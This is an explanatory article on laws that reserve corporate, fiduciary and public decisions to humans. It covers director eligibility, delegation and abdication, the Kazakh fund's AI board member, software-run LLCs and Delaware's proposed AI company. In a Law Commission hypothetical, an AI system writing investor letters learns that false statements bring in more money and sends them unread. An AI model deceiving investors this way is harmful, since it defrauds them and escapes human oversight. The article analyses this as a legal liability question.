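# Legal requirements that a human make fiduciary, corporate and administrative decisions

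## What does it mean for the law to require that a human decide?

Many laws reserve decisions to human beings. Under the company statutes of many countries, only a human can be a director. Trust law and company law limit how far trustees and directors can delegate their decisions. Legislatures give public powers to a named minister or official, and courts expect that official to consider the relevant factors and explain the outcome. Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about people. Such rules exist in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia and many other places.

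Legal requirements that a human decide have no common origin. Apart from the data protection rules, lawmakers and judges made most of them before anyone could seriously propose that software run a company or a benefits office. They were addressing other problems, such as absent directors and ministers who signed whatever a clerk gave them. The requirements therefore differ in substance. They can mean that a human must hold the post, that this particular human may not delegate the decision, that somebody must have thought about it, or that the person affected can insist on a human answer. A company or agency that leaves all the reasoning to an AI system and keeps a human to sign could comply with some of these rules while breaking others.

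### Persons, fiduciaries and delegates

A *natural person* is a human being. A *legal person* is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. The chair of a bank's board is a natural person and the bank is not, but both are legal persons, so the bank can own its head office and a customer can sue it in its own name. A legal person does not need to have a mind. The Law Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, a discussion paper from the body that proposes law reform for England and Wales, mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand that are legal persons.

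AI systems do not have legal personhood. The European Parliament raised the idea of a special legal status for robots in 2017, but it was never adopted. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) reports that AI systems in the United States have no rights or duties of their own, and that four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have passed statutes to keep it that way. Tennessee's April 2026 statute excludes algorithms, software and "any type of machine" from the word "person", according to the bill-tracking page *HB 849* (FastDemocracy, 2025). These bans change little for now. Alexander and Caviola think their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later.

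So nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system. A human or company has to be responsible for what the system does, but the Law Commission worries that in some cases no one will fit the legal definition of the person at fault.

A *fiduciary* holds power over someone else's affairs and must use it loyally and carefully for that person's benefit, as a trustee does when investing money for children too young to manage it. In *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court described this loyalty as "single-minded". Trustees and company directors are the settled examples. The case concerned car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders, and the court held that these dealers were not fiduciaries. Everyone in such a deal is visibly looking after their own interests, and an offer to find a customer suitable finance is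 not a promise to put the customer first. The distinction matters for AI because fiduciaries, unlike ordinary businesses dealing with customers at arm's length, owe duties about how they make decisions.

*Delegation* means giving someone else the power to decide while remaining responsible for choosing and supervising them. A board delegates when it lets its finance chief approve spending up to $1 million. *Abdication* means giving up a decision-making power that the law requires its holder to keep. A board would abdicate if it bound itself to follow every instruction from its largest lender.

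A New Zealand judge held in 1995 that directors may delegate a great deal but "cannot delegate the management function itself". The German company lawyer Florian Möslein, who quotes the ruling in *Robots in the Boardroom*, adds that most company laws do not specify which decisions belong to that function.

The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Grimes v. Donald* (1996) suggests that a board can delegate a great deal and still be managing the company under Delaware law. The board of DSC Communications, a telecoms manufacturer, had agreed that its chief executive, James Donald, would be responsible for the company's general management. If Donald judged in good faith that the board had interfered unreasonably, and the board did not put matters right, he could treat himself as dismissed and collect, among other payments, his salary of more than $650,000 a year for up to six and a half years.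 A stockholder, C.L. Grimes, argued that the directors had abdicated their role by making it so expensive to overrule Donald. The court accepted that a stockholder may sue directly over abdication, but it dismissed Grimes's claim.

### Four kinds of rule

Sorting the rules by what they regulate is useful because each applies at a different point when an AI system does a human's thinking.

*Eligibility rules* determine who may hold an office. For example, the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* provides that each director "shall be a natural person". Other rules govern what directors do in office.

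*Delegation rules* determine whether the holder of the office may pass the decision to someone else. The same section of the Delaware Code places a company's business under the management or direction of its board. The Delaware Courts have called this arrangement the "bedrock" of the state's company law, and *Grimes* concerned how much of that authority a board can give away. Similarly, in public law, if a statute gives a power to a particular official, a court may have to decide whether a deputy or an outside contractor could lawfully have used it.

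*Process rules* govern how the holder reaches the decision and explains it. A British public authority must take account of everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. In the Law Commission's example, an authority deciding a spousal visa application must consider whether the applicant and partner are really a couple and ignore the applicant's hair colour. A court can ask a human official what she considered. With an opaque AI system, it may be possible to show that the relationship counted but very hard to show that the hair colour didn't. Where the authority owes reasons, they must let the applicant see why she lost and whether a challenge is worth bringing. Directors also face process rules, chiefly a duty to inform themselves before they vote.

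*Individual rights* are what a person affected by the decision may demand. Their best-known source is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts *solely automated decisions*, those made without meaningful human involvement. The UK's amended rules on such decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

| Kind of rule | Example | Who can enforce it |
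|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Every director of a Delaware company must be a natural person | A stockholder or director, by asking the Delaware Court of Chancery to rule on the appointment |
| Delegation | A Delaware board may not abdicate its management of the company | A stockholder, by suing directly |
| Process | A UK public authority must weigh the relevant factors and no others | A person with a sufficient interest in the decision, by judicial review |
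| Individual rights | GDPR Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions about a person | The person concerned, or a data protection authority |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. A breach of an eligibility rule is easy to spot, since anyone with a list of the directors can see whether they are all human. Breaches of delegation and process rules are harder to spot because they happen in a meeting or in someone's private reasoning, which the people entitled to complain usually did not witness. According to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*, the Law Commission has begun a project on automated decisions by public bodies and considers judicial review, the official route for challenging such decisions, "not well-suited" to scrutinising them.

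### Degrees of reliance on a machine

No one disputes that a director may lawfully read a computer's sales forecast. A system that bought and sold companies with no human involved would plainly raise the question of who decided. Most real uses fall between these extremes, so a scale is useful.

Möslein borrows a classification of AI that Anand Rao published in 2016 on a blog of the consultancy PwC. It sorts AI by who holds the *decision rights*, meaning the power to make the choice. With *assisted* AI, the machine carries out particular tasks and humans keep all the decision rights. For example, a model estimates what a division is worth, and the board decides whether to sell it. With *augmented* AI, humans and machines share the decision rights and learn from each other. A bank might let its model decide applications for small loans and send the large ones to staff, whose decisions then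 help to retrain the model. With *autonomous* AI, the machine holds all the decision rights, which may be because people have come to trust it that far, or because the decisions come too fast or involve too much data for a human to make them.

Möslein regards the scale as "more like a continuum" than a set of separate categories. For company law, he distinguishes only between AI that supports directors, whether assisted or augmented, and AI that replaces them. In *Robots in the boardroom*, a revised version of the work, Möslein (2025) still takes a fairly permissive view of support, accepting that directors can delegate decision rights to AI within limits, so long as they retain ultimate oversight of management.

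The scale is a poor fit for a common arrangement in which the system's recommendation takes effect unless a human objects, or the human sees a screen with "approve" already selected. This is formally assisted AI, because the human holds every decision right and could refuse at any moment, but in practice the machine decides every case in which the human does nothing. The scale records who has the power to choose but not whether they use it, which may well be what matters for a legal rule about human decisions.

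Human review also varies in thoroughness. One reviewer reads everything, another reads only the summaries, and a third opens one file in twenty. The extreme case is *nominal sign-off*, in which a human formally approves a machine's output without independently considering it. An outsider can find it hard to tell these reviewers apart, because someone who studies each file and agrees with the machine every time leaves the same record of approvals as someone who studied nothing.

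### The unread-approval test

We can test any rule that seems to require a human decision against the case at the far end of that range, where a human approves every AI output without reading it. The test asks which rule that would break, who could prove it, and what the consequences would be.

Suppose the human keeps the title, signs the decision and appears in the minutes of the meeting, but leaves the judgment to a machine. If this practice breaks no rule, the law in that area requires only a human signature. If it does break a rule, the rule may still have little effect, because the only evidence may be the signer's memory. Even if someone can prove the breach, the only consequence may be an order to take the decision again, which the same person could do with the same machine.

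The test also separates two reasons for wanting a human to decide. One is to have someone who can be held accountable, which a signature seems enough to provide. The other is to have a human mind consider the question, with whatever sense of proportion or mercy that brings, and merely signing the decision doesn't seem to help with this at all.

When liability depends on what someone knew, not reading a document can protect them. The Law Commission imagines a company that has an AI system write and send all its letters to investors. The system learns that false statements bring in more money, and no employee reads the letters. It is a crime under the Financial Services Act 2012 to make such statements knowingly or recklessly. The Commission thinks it may be difficult to prove knowledge or recklessness against a company whose staff never saw the letters and may not have foreseen the risk. A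 manager who approved each letter without reading it would know no more about the contents, though a prosecutor might find recklessness easier to argue.

Three invented cases show how the test works in different areas of law.

The directors of a Delaware company meet to consider selling its medical-devices division. An AI system has valued the division, compared three bids, recommended one and drafted the resolution. All five directors are human, and all five vote in favour without having opened the file. A stockholder who thinks the price is too low would first have to discover that no director read the file. She would then have to explain why that was unlawful, either because the board abdicated or because it failed to inform itself, and the board may have done nothing unlawful. By the time she gets to court, the buyer may already own the division. Could a judge undo the sale or make the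 directors pay damages?

Suppose a statute allows the head of a US federal agency to cancel research grants. A model reviews 4,000 grants, marks 600 for cancellation and writes a page of reasons for each. The agency head signs all 600 cancellations in an afternoon. A university that loses its grant receives a letter with the agency head's signature and reasons that make sense. Did the agency head make the decision, as the statute requires? Are the reasons the agency's if no one there had thought of them before the letter went out? The university's lawyers can ask for the agency's records, but those may contain the letter and nothing about how the agency head came to sign it. Even if a court set the cancellation aside, the agency might be free to run the model again.

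A German bank uses a model to assess loan applications. Whenever the model recommends refusal, an employee has to click to confirm, and does so about once every ten seconds. An applicant learns only that she will not get the loan. As an ordinary lender, the bank is not her fiduciary, so she cannot complain of disloyalty. Her best hope is probably data protection law, where her position depends on whether ten seconds and a click are enough to make the refusal a human decision. She is the one entitled to complain, but the bank holds the log that shows how quickly the employee confirmed the refusal.

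## Can an AI be a company director or chief executive?

An AI cannot be a director of a Delaware company, because Delaware law requires directors to be natural persons. Most other major company statutes have a similar rule. California and Nevada also require natural persons, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, a note for corporate lawyers, and Nevada sets a minimum age of 18. In Australia, section 201B of the Corporations Act requires directors to be individuals aged at least 18. A German public company has a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and monitors the managers. Sections 76(3) and 100(1) of the Stock Corporation Act require members of both boards to be natural persons with full legal capacity, which also excludes minors.

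Until recently, the practical question about these statutes was whether one company could be a director of another. An AI system is even further from meeting the requirement than a company is, because it is neither a natural person nor a legal person.

The United Kingdom is less strict. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires only one director to be a natural person, and the others can be companies. In 2015 Parliament passed a requirement that every director be a natural person, subject to exceptions, but ministers had still not brought it into force ten years later. Software cannot itself be a director, because the Act defines a director as a "person" who occupies the position. It would have to act through a company, a possibility that academics have written about a good deal.

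| Place | Who can be a director | Who can be a chief executive or other officer |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Natural persons only | No express rule |
| California | Natural persons only | No express rule |
| Nevada | Natural persons aged 18 or over | Natural persons only |
| Germany (public companies) | Natural persons with full legal capacity, on both boards | Same rule, since the management board runs the company |
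| Australia | Individuals aged 18 or over | No express rule for a chief executive who is not a director |
| United Kingdom | At least one natural person; the rest can be companies | No express rule |

If a Delaware company appointed an AI as a director anyway, a court would probably ignore the AI's vote and let a resolution stand if enough humans had supported it. A Delaware board normally acts by a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum, so the company would have a serious problem only if the AI had cast the deciding vote or the board had too few humans for a quorum. Company statutes often validate the decisions of improperly appointed directors, but they were written for humans. The British provision, section 161, covers the acts of "a person acting as a director", so a company might not be able to use it for software. The government can direct a British company with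 no human director to appoint one, and ignoring the direction is an offence.

### Officers

Officers are the people a board appoints to run the company day to day, such as the chief executive and the finance chief. Section 142 of the Delaware Code leaves their titles and duties to the company's bylaws or its board, and does not expressly require officers to be human. But it allows "the same person" to hold several offices, and section 312 of the California Corporations Code uses the same phrase.

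A commentary on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish notes, discusses what this could mean in California. The state's code provides that "person" includes a corporation as well as a natural person. Courts usually read "includes" as widening a definition, so the term may cover more than those two, and perhaps a company could have a "President AI". The argument would fail in Nevada, which requires all officers to be natural persons.

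The Californian argument is ingenious but weak. An open-ended definition of "person" might well include a partnership or a trust, but it is a much bigger step to include something that the law does not otherwise treat as a person. Agency law, which governs when one person's acts bind another, is also a problem. Officers bind the company as its agents, and according to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the case law, a computer program cannot be an agent because it is a tool of whoever uses it. A contract that "President AI" concluded would probably still bind the company, but not because of the title. Delaware's officers also owe the company fiduciary duties, which a program cannot owe, so no one in that office would owe them.

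Companies have nonetheless given AI programs such titles. NetDragon, a Chinese games company, announced in 2022 that a program called Tang Yu would be the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn 2026) describes a more informative example, in which the AI has no title. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna has chosen the stock, set the prices and hired the staff since April 2026. Luna does much of what the chief executive of a small retailer would do. The rules on officers do not affect this arrangement, because the humans behind the experiment can put Luna's decisions into effect as their own.

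### Kazakhstan's AI director

The best test so far of whether anyone enforces a natural-person rule comes from Kazakhstan. The government is the only shareholder of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's $88 billion sovereign wealth fund, and in autumn 2025 it appointed an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the fund's board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh-language model, and the fund gave it the board's decisions since 2008 to analyse. It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio.

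SKAI attended its first board meeting later that year, chaired by Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) records that SKAI reported a 75% rise in the fund's purchases from domestic producers in a year, to 721 billion tenge. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI also "voted on all the items".

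Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's statute on joint stock companies provides that "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person". When an association of minority shareholders questioned the appointment, the fund relied on a separate statute that governs the fund itself, under which the sole shareholder elects the board. Unicase Law Firm's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) gives good reasons to doubt this defence. The fund's statute settles who elects the directors, not who is eligible, and it leaves the general company statute in force wherever it makes no special provision. If the defence worked, the government could presumably also elect a company to the board, which Kazakh law does not allow. Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator also thinks the appointment breaks the law.

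SKAI remained on the fund's board. In 2026 the national railway company, which the fund owns, filed a draft listing document in Hong Kong. Its chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, published on HKEXnews, describes SKAI as an additional member of the board "on a pilot basis".

The reason may be that nobody with the right to sue had much incentive to, even though the rule was plain and the breach was public. Under Article 58, a director who missed the meeting or voted against a board decision can challenge it in court. A shareholder can do so if the decision is unlawful and harms the company's interests or the shareholder's own. Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, and the directors owe their seats to the same government.

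Outsiders bear the risk that a court will annul a board decision because of SKAI's involvement. The board decides on bond issues and other borrowing worth 1% or more of the fund's equity, and on buying or selling large stakes in companies. Unicase advises investors to obtain written promises of compensation in case of annulment. It also notes that Kazakh directors may not delegate their functions and that SKAI cannot sign a postal ballot, so an employee who signs for it may be exercising a delegated vote. It is unclear whether that ballot counts towards the quorum.

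The chance of an annulment is probably small. The Hong Kong document lists six human directors, so SKAI's vote would change a result only if the humans split three to three. A strict court could still treat an ineligible member's presence as a defect in itself.

Other companies have been more careful about the legal position. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, announced that VITAL, a program for assessing biotechnology companies, had joined its board with a vote on investments. The firm later described VITAL as an observer. In 2024 International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, created the post of AI observer for Aiden Insight, a system from the technology company G42 that follows board discussions and offers analysis as they happen. An observer has no vote, so rules requiring directors to be natural persons don't apply to it, and the directors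 can still follow all its recommendations. However, Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, although this was "very uncommon".

### Putting a company around the software

If the law will not recognise software as a person, someone could try to give the software control of a legal person instead. The law professor Shawn Bayern set out a way to do this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). It uses the *limited liability company* (LLC), an American form of business that lets its owners, or *members*, arrange its management almost entirely by contract. There are four steps:

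1. A human forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The human adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the LLC, which commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The human transfers money or other property to the company.
4. The human withdraws, and the company carries on with no members.

The software is still not a legal person, but it now controls the LLC, which is one. If it rents a server, the LLC is the tenant and pays the bill. No human can overrule the software from inside the company.

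The arrangement depends on the fourth step. LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that in the uniform act, a model statute that many states have adopted, this is a default rule that the operating agreement can change. His argument would probably fail in Delaware, where the statute defines an LLC as having at least one member. As a fallback, he suggests two LLCs that own each other, so that each has a member without needing a human one.

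Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern was reading too much into a gap in the drafting. Legislatures wrote these statutes for businesses that people own, and Scherer did not think they had accidentally given machines legal personhood. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's reading in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and was alarmed by it. LoPucki thought software-run companies would be most successful in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. He also doubted that governments could stop them, because American states do not know who controls the companies they register, companies can easily move their registration, and states compete for the fees.

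No court seems to have decided who is right about the memberless LLC. Scherer's prediction about judges is more convincing, since it is hard to imagine a judge making a special effort to protect a company with no people in it. But the dispute matters less for executive judgment than it seems to, because an owner can stay on as the sole member, tell the LLC to follow the software, and never check on it again. Delaware lets an LLC agreement remove fiduciary duties, though not the basic contractual duty of good faith and fair dealing, so there may be nobody who can complain that the owner failed to exercise judgment. The rule that directors must be natural persons does not apply, because an LLC need not have directors.

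Wyoming has given software a formal role in management. A 2021 statute created a special kind of LLC for *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), which run on rules written into blockchain software. As first enacted, it let the founders choose whether the members or an algorithm would manage the DAO. An algorithmically managed DAO still had members, and the statute required its software to be updatable. These programs mostly carry out rules that people have set in advance, such as paying out money after a vote, so Wyoming was not really authorising a machine to exercise judgment.

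A software-run company could also become a director wherever the law allows companies on boards. In the UK, a company with one human director could appoint a software-run LLC as its second, and the LLC would vote as its software decided. Unicase notes that the Astana International Financial Centre, a zone of Kazakhstan with its own commercial law, also accepts legal entities as directors. France requires a company that sits on a board to name a human as its permanent representative, who carries the same liability as a director. British law is weaker on this point. In *Holland v Revenue and Customs* (2010), the UK Supreme Court decided by three to two that a man who made a corporate director's decisions was not, for that reason alone, a director of the companies it directed, so he was not liable as one. If software made those decisions instead, there might be nobody to hold responsible.

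American corporations have less flexibility. *Codifying Command* (Kelley 2026) proposes some interim routes, including a power of attorney, a company as a "wrapper" for the AI, and bylaws that delegate decisions to it. The power of attorney looks doubtful in Delaware, where directors cannot vote by proxy, and a wrapper cannot be elected to a board that admits only natural persons. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code may offer a better route. It allows a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, to give the board's powers to some other "person or persons", and an LLC counts as a person. A founder could in principle give an LLC the board's powers and let software run the LLC, though a public company's investors would presumably object.

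### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware may soon make many of these workarounds unnecessary. A state committee has drafted a bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), for a new kind of entity called an *artificial intelligence company* (AIC). An AIC would have to have an AI agent as its manager. The draft defines such an agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on them "without routine human supervision or intervention". If the AIC lost its manager, its owner would have to run the business and designate a new AI agent within 30 days. Ordinary Delaware corporations would still need human directors.

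Each AIC would have exactly one member, either a human or an ordinary Delaware business entity. An AIC could not own another AIC, which rules out the simplest version of Bayern's loop. The member would owe the company duties of loyalty and care, and would have to keep it *adequately capitalised*. Among other things, the company's assets would have to exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash or something close to it. In return, the member would not be liable for the AIC's debts merely as its owner. This protection would not cover a member who used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or who let it do business outside its stated purpose.

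The draft addresses cases in which a company escapes blame because no employee knew what its software was telling investors. It presumes that an AIC and its agent know every fact that the agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the consequences that an ordinarily prudent individual would have foreseen. A prosecutor or claimant would therefore not need to find a human with a guilty mind. No equally direct rule applies to an ordinary company whose directors sign whatever the software produces, so in this one respect the law would be stricter for a company openly run by a machine.

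AICs would exist only within a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial with some rules relaxed. A committee that includes the Secretary of State and the Attorney General would choose the participants, and no one could appeal its decisions. Each trial would last up to 24 months, and the programme 30 months. An AIC could not be a bank, and it would have to warn anyone it dealt with that it was part of a temporary trial. The public could not obtain the records participants gave regulators.

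The proposal was still a draft on 19 November 2026, according to Quinn, and Spotlight Delaware (2026) expects legislators to introduce it in 2027. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents about it, as TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported.

Supporters of the AIC argue that software will run businesses whether or not the law provides for it. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) point out that the law of several states does not clearly prevent this now. They want to bring the practice into an entity that victims can sue and officials can shut down, and they think it will otherwise move offshore. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that rejecting the AIC would prevent AI-run companies.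 However, neither writer is neutral, because Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would run the trial, and John Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing it.

The plan's weak point is its liability shield. The lawyer John Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of such a company. He also reports, with a link to her argument, that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the shield would work. A minimum capital requirement would help suppliers with unpaid invoices but do little for the victims of an accident that cost a hundred times that amount. Delaware also has money at stake, as LoPucki's warning about competition for fees seems to have anticipated. Company taxes and fees bring in about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new kind of entity would be a "huge benefit" to the state.

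### Should boards be able to elect an AI?

Some scholars would change the rule for ordinary corporations as well. The best-known proposal is Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), which Heminway reviews in *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026). Li wants AI systems to serve as independent directors, the outsiders on a board who are meant to monitor management. They would be a minority of the board, with a role between that of a human fiduciary and a tool. Legislatures would have to drop the natural-person rule, set a minimum number of human directors, and give shareholders a right to sue the AI directors.

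The argument that an AI director would be more independent than a human one has some force. Human directors usually need management's approval to join a board, and they often move in the same social circles as the people they monitor. Resnick's *The Independence Illusion* gives the example of Block, the payments company led by Jack Dorsey, whose board agreed to spend $300 million on a struggling music service owned by Dorsey's friend Jay-Z. A court called it a terrible business decision by all accounts but dismissed the shareholders' suit because friendship alone did not disqualify the directors. An AI has no friends on the board and no career to protect. Resnick adds that engineers can test and correct a biased program, but nobody can do the same for a director's bias towards a friend.

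SKAI suggests, however, that an AI director may not be independent in practice. It is formally an independent director, but it runs on a computer owned by one of the fund's companies, and the record it analyses consists largely of the board's own past decisions. A company's management would probably choose the AI director's supplier, decide what documents it saw, and be able to replace it with a more agreeable model. Resnick complains that whoever selects human directors gains a hold over them, and that seems at least as true of software. Outside audits might help if the auditors did not also depend on management.

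*Beyond Human Oversight* (Daeenabi 2025) makes a more modest case, based on freedom of contract, that companies should be allowed to elect AI directors alongside humans and organisations. Investors who dislike the idea can presumably buy shares in other companies. The change would be simple to draft.

The main objection is that a program cannot be held accountable. It has no assets to pay damages with, and a court cannot imprison it or ban it from future boards. There is also no test of its fitness. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that nobody can vouch that a bot is "fit and proper to sit on a board". Even Pippa Begg, whose company sells AI software to boards, called a formal vote for AI "a dangerous leap". Yermasheva (2026), in *What Is Samruk-Kazyna?*, reported that the Kazakh authorities arrested the fund's chief executive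 in November 2026 on suspicion of corruption. The fund had a new chief executive by 1 December. The case has no reported connection with SKAI, but if SKAI had done something wrong, the authorities could have arrested only the people around it.

Reformers can reply that human directors seldom pay either. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found only 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. Insurers and the companies paid in the rest. This weakens the argument about assets but leaves the one about deterrence mostly intact, because directors also fear disgrace and, in bad cases, prison. Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, whose work Li builds on, proposed in 2014 that companies should be able to hire a firm to provide board services. Their proposal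 offers a possible compromise, because a firm that supplied an AI director and answered for its mistakes would at least have money and a reputation to protect.

Heminway, who sits on boards and advises others, is not persuaded that she should recommend an AI director to any of them. She also wonders how much Li's artificial fiduciaries would differ from the general-purpose AI tools that directors already use to help them make decisions.

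### Bills to keep AI out

Several American legislatures are moving the other way. The four existing state bans on AI personhood do not deal specifically with boards, but they could settle whether an AI can be a company officer. If a company statute provides for an office to be held by a "person", and the state's definition of a person excludes software and applies to that statute, an AI could not hold the office.

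Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and bar them from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company. Any such appointment would be void. Ohio was not among the four states that Alexander and Caviola listed in 2026 as having enacted such bans, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the legislature's two-year session on 31 December 2026.

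Delaware is considering whether to let AI agents manage companies. However, a state act effective from 23 April 2026 prevents them from holding a licence as a nurse or physician, or using those titles, according to the law firm MoFo.

A ban like Ohio's would have forced Samruk-Kazyna to remove SKAI from its list of directors, if someone had been willing to enforce it. It would not have affected Aiden Insight, which has no vote. It also would not stop a board of humans from always voting as their software recommends, though the directors' separate duty to use their own judgment might.

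## May directors follow an AI's judgment while keeping their seats?

Company law in Delaware, Britain, Germany and Australia generally lets human directors follow an AI's advice, and no rule limits how often they can agree with it. They must remain free to reject the advice and know enough about the decision to be able to do so. The consequences of ignoring these conditions vary a lot, and are usually very minor for a Delaware director who is careless but honest.

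### Advice and binding commitments

Delaware's test for whether a board has given up its role under section 141(a) comes from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956). Stockholders of an oil company had tried to commit its directors to vote as a group of agents decided, or as an arbitrator decided if the agents could not agree. The Court of Chancery would not enforce an agreement that took from the directors "in a very substantial way their duty to use their own best judgment". The Delaware Supreme Court reversed on other grounds but has repeatedly endorsed the test. *Abercrombie* is probably the closest precedent for a board that promises to vote according to an AI system's output, because the system would fill the arbitrator's role.

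*Grimes v. Donald*, the case about the telecoms chief executive whose contract made him expensive to overrule, suggests how far a board can limit its own freedom without failing the test. The court pointed out that a board which has decided to make bricks has less freedom to make bottles. Most large decisions make some later ones more expensive, and this alone is not abdication. The same reasoning would probably protect a board that had dismissed its analysts and rebuilt its purchasing around an AI system, because the board could still overrule the system, even if doing so were very expensive.

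A contract that stops the board from acting is harder to defend. Moelis & Company, an investment bank, signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, the day before its shares began trading. The board needed his written consent for 18 categories of action, which covered nearly everything a board does. Laster (2024), the Chancery judge in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, held that these requirements violated section 141(a). He reasoned that directors can freely decide to follow their chairman's advice, but this agreement had an effect only when they wanted to do something else.

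Delaware's legislature quickly responded to the ruling by passing section 122(18), which took effect on 1 August 2024 and lets companies make such agreements with current or prospective stockholders. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster because the plaintiff had waited nine years to sue. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) explains that the court did not decide whether the agreement was consistent with section 141(a).

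A board that follows an AI because it finds the AI persuasive has not bound itself to anything, so Laster's point about advice still holds. But section 122(18) may also have made it easier to bind a board to software. A company could promise an investor that it would make no acquisitions without the investor's consent, and the investor could be an LLC that always follows its software's output. The directors would then have no power to remove the software's veto. A supplier of AI software could not use the section this way unless it held stock in the company or planned to.

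Boards can also give software a veto informally. The managing director of Deep Knowledge Ventures, the Hong Kong firm with the VITAL program, said its board had agreed to make only investments that VITAL corroborated. In the lecture *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, the Chief Justice of New South Wales finds this hard to reconcile with collective decision-making by a board (Bell, 2026). The practice would probably be lawful in Delaware, provided the directors could drop it at any meeting.

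### Relying on a report

Directors are "fully protected" under Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers good-faith reliance on reports from "any other person" whose expertise the director reasonably trusts and whom the company selected with reasonable care.

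An AI system is almost certainly not an "other person", since Delaware's general definition of the word covers individuals and various kinds of organisation. This part of the section therefore doesn't protect a director who privately asks a chatbot whether to buy a company. However, if the finance chief presents the same answer to the board in a memo, it becomes an officer's report. An outside firm that ran the model and vouched for the result could also qualify as an expert. So the protection depends heavily on which human presents the AI's answer to the board, even if that human added nothing to it.

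In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute about a departing Disney president's severance pay, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways for a stockholder to defeat a defence based on expert advice. One is to show that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert. A stockholder could use this argument against directors who never opened the expert's report, although they could say that they relied on an officer's oral summary.

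Directors who do read the report can rely heavily on it. In *Rosenblatt v. Getty Oil* (1985), two oil companies planning a merger had left the estimate of their reserves to an outside engineering firm. A stockholder argued that this was an improper delegation and lost. The Delaware Supreme Court treated an informed decision to delegate a task as a business judgment like any other.

### How careful does a Delaware board have to be?

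The *business judgment rule* is a presumption that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in what they honestly believed to be the company's interest. A stockholder who wants a court to examine the decision itself has to rebut the presumption. To rebut it on the ground that the directors were uninformed, she has to show gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake.

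The best-known board to fail this test was that of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company. In September 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, called a meeting at short notice and spoke for 20 minutes about selling the company for $55 a share. The directors approved the sale after about two hours, without a valuation study. Van Gorkom signed the merger agreement that evening, before he or any other director had read it. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors grossly negligent, even though $55 was well above the market price. It rejected their defence under section 141(e), which it said protected "good faith, not blind, reliance".

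*Van Gorkom* looks like a precedent against approving an AI's work unread, but directors have less to fear from it now than they did in 1985. The case settled for $23.5 million, nearly all of it paid by the directors' insurer and the buyer's side. Directors' insurance then became harder to get, and in 1986 Delaware's legislature enacted section 102(b)(7), which lets a company's certificate of incorporation exempt directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care. Most public companies have done this. The exemption doesn't cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law, and a court can still block a deal before it closes. Since 2022 companies have been able to protect senior officers too, but not against claims that belong to the company itself.

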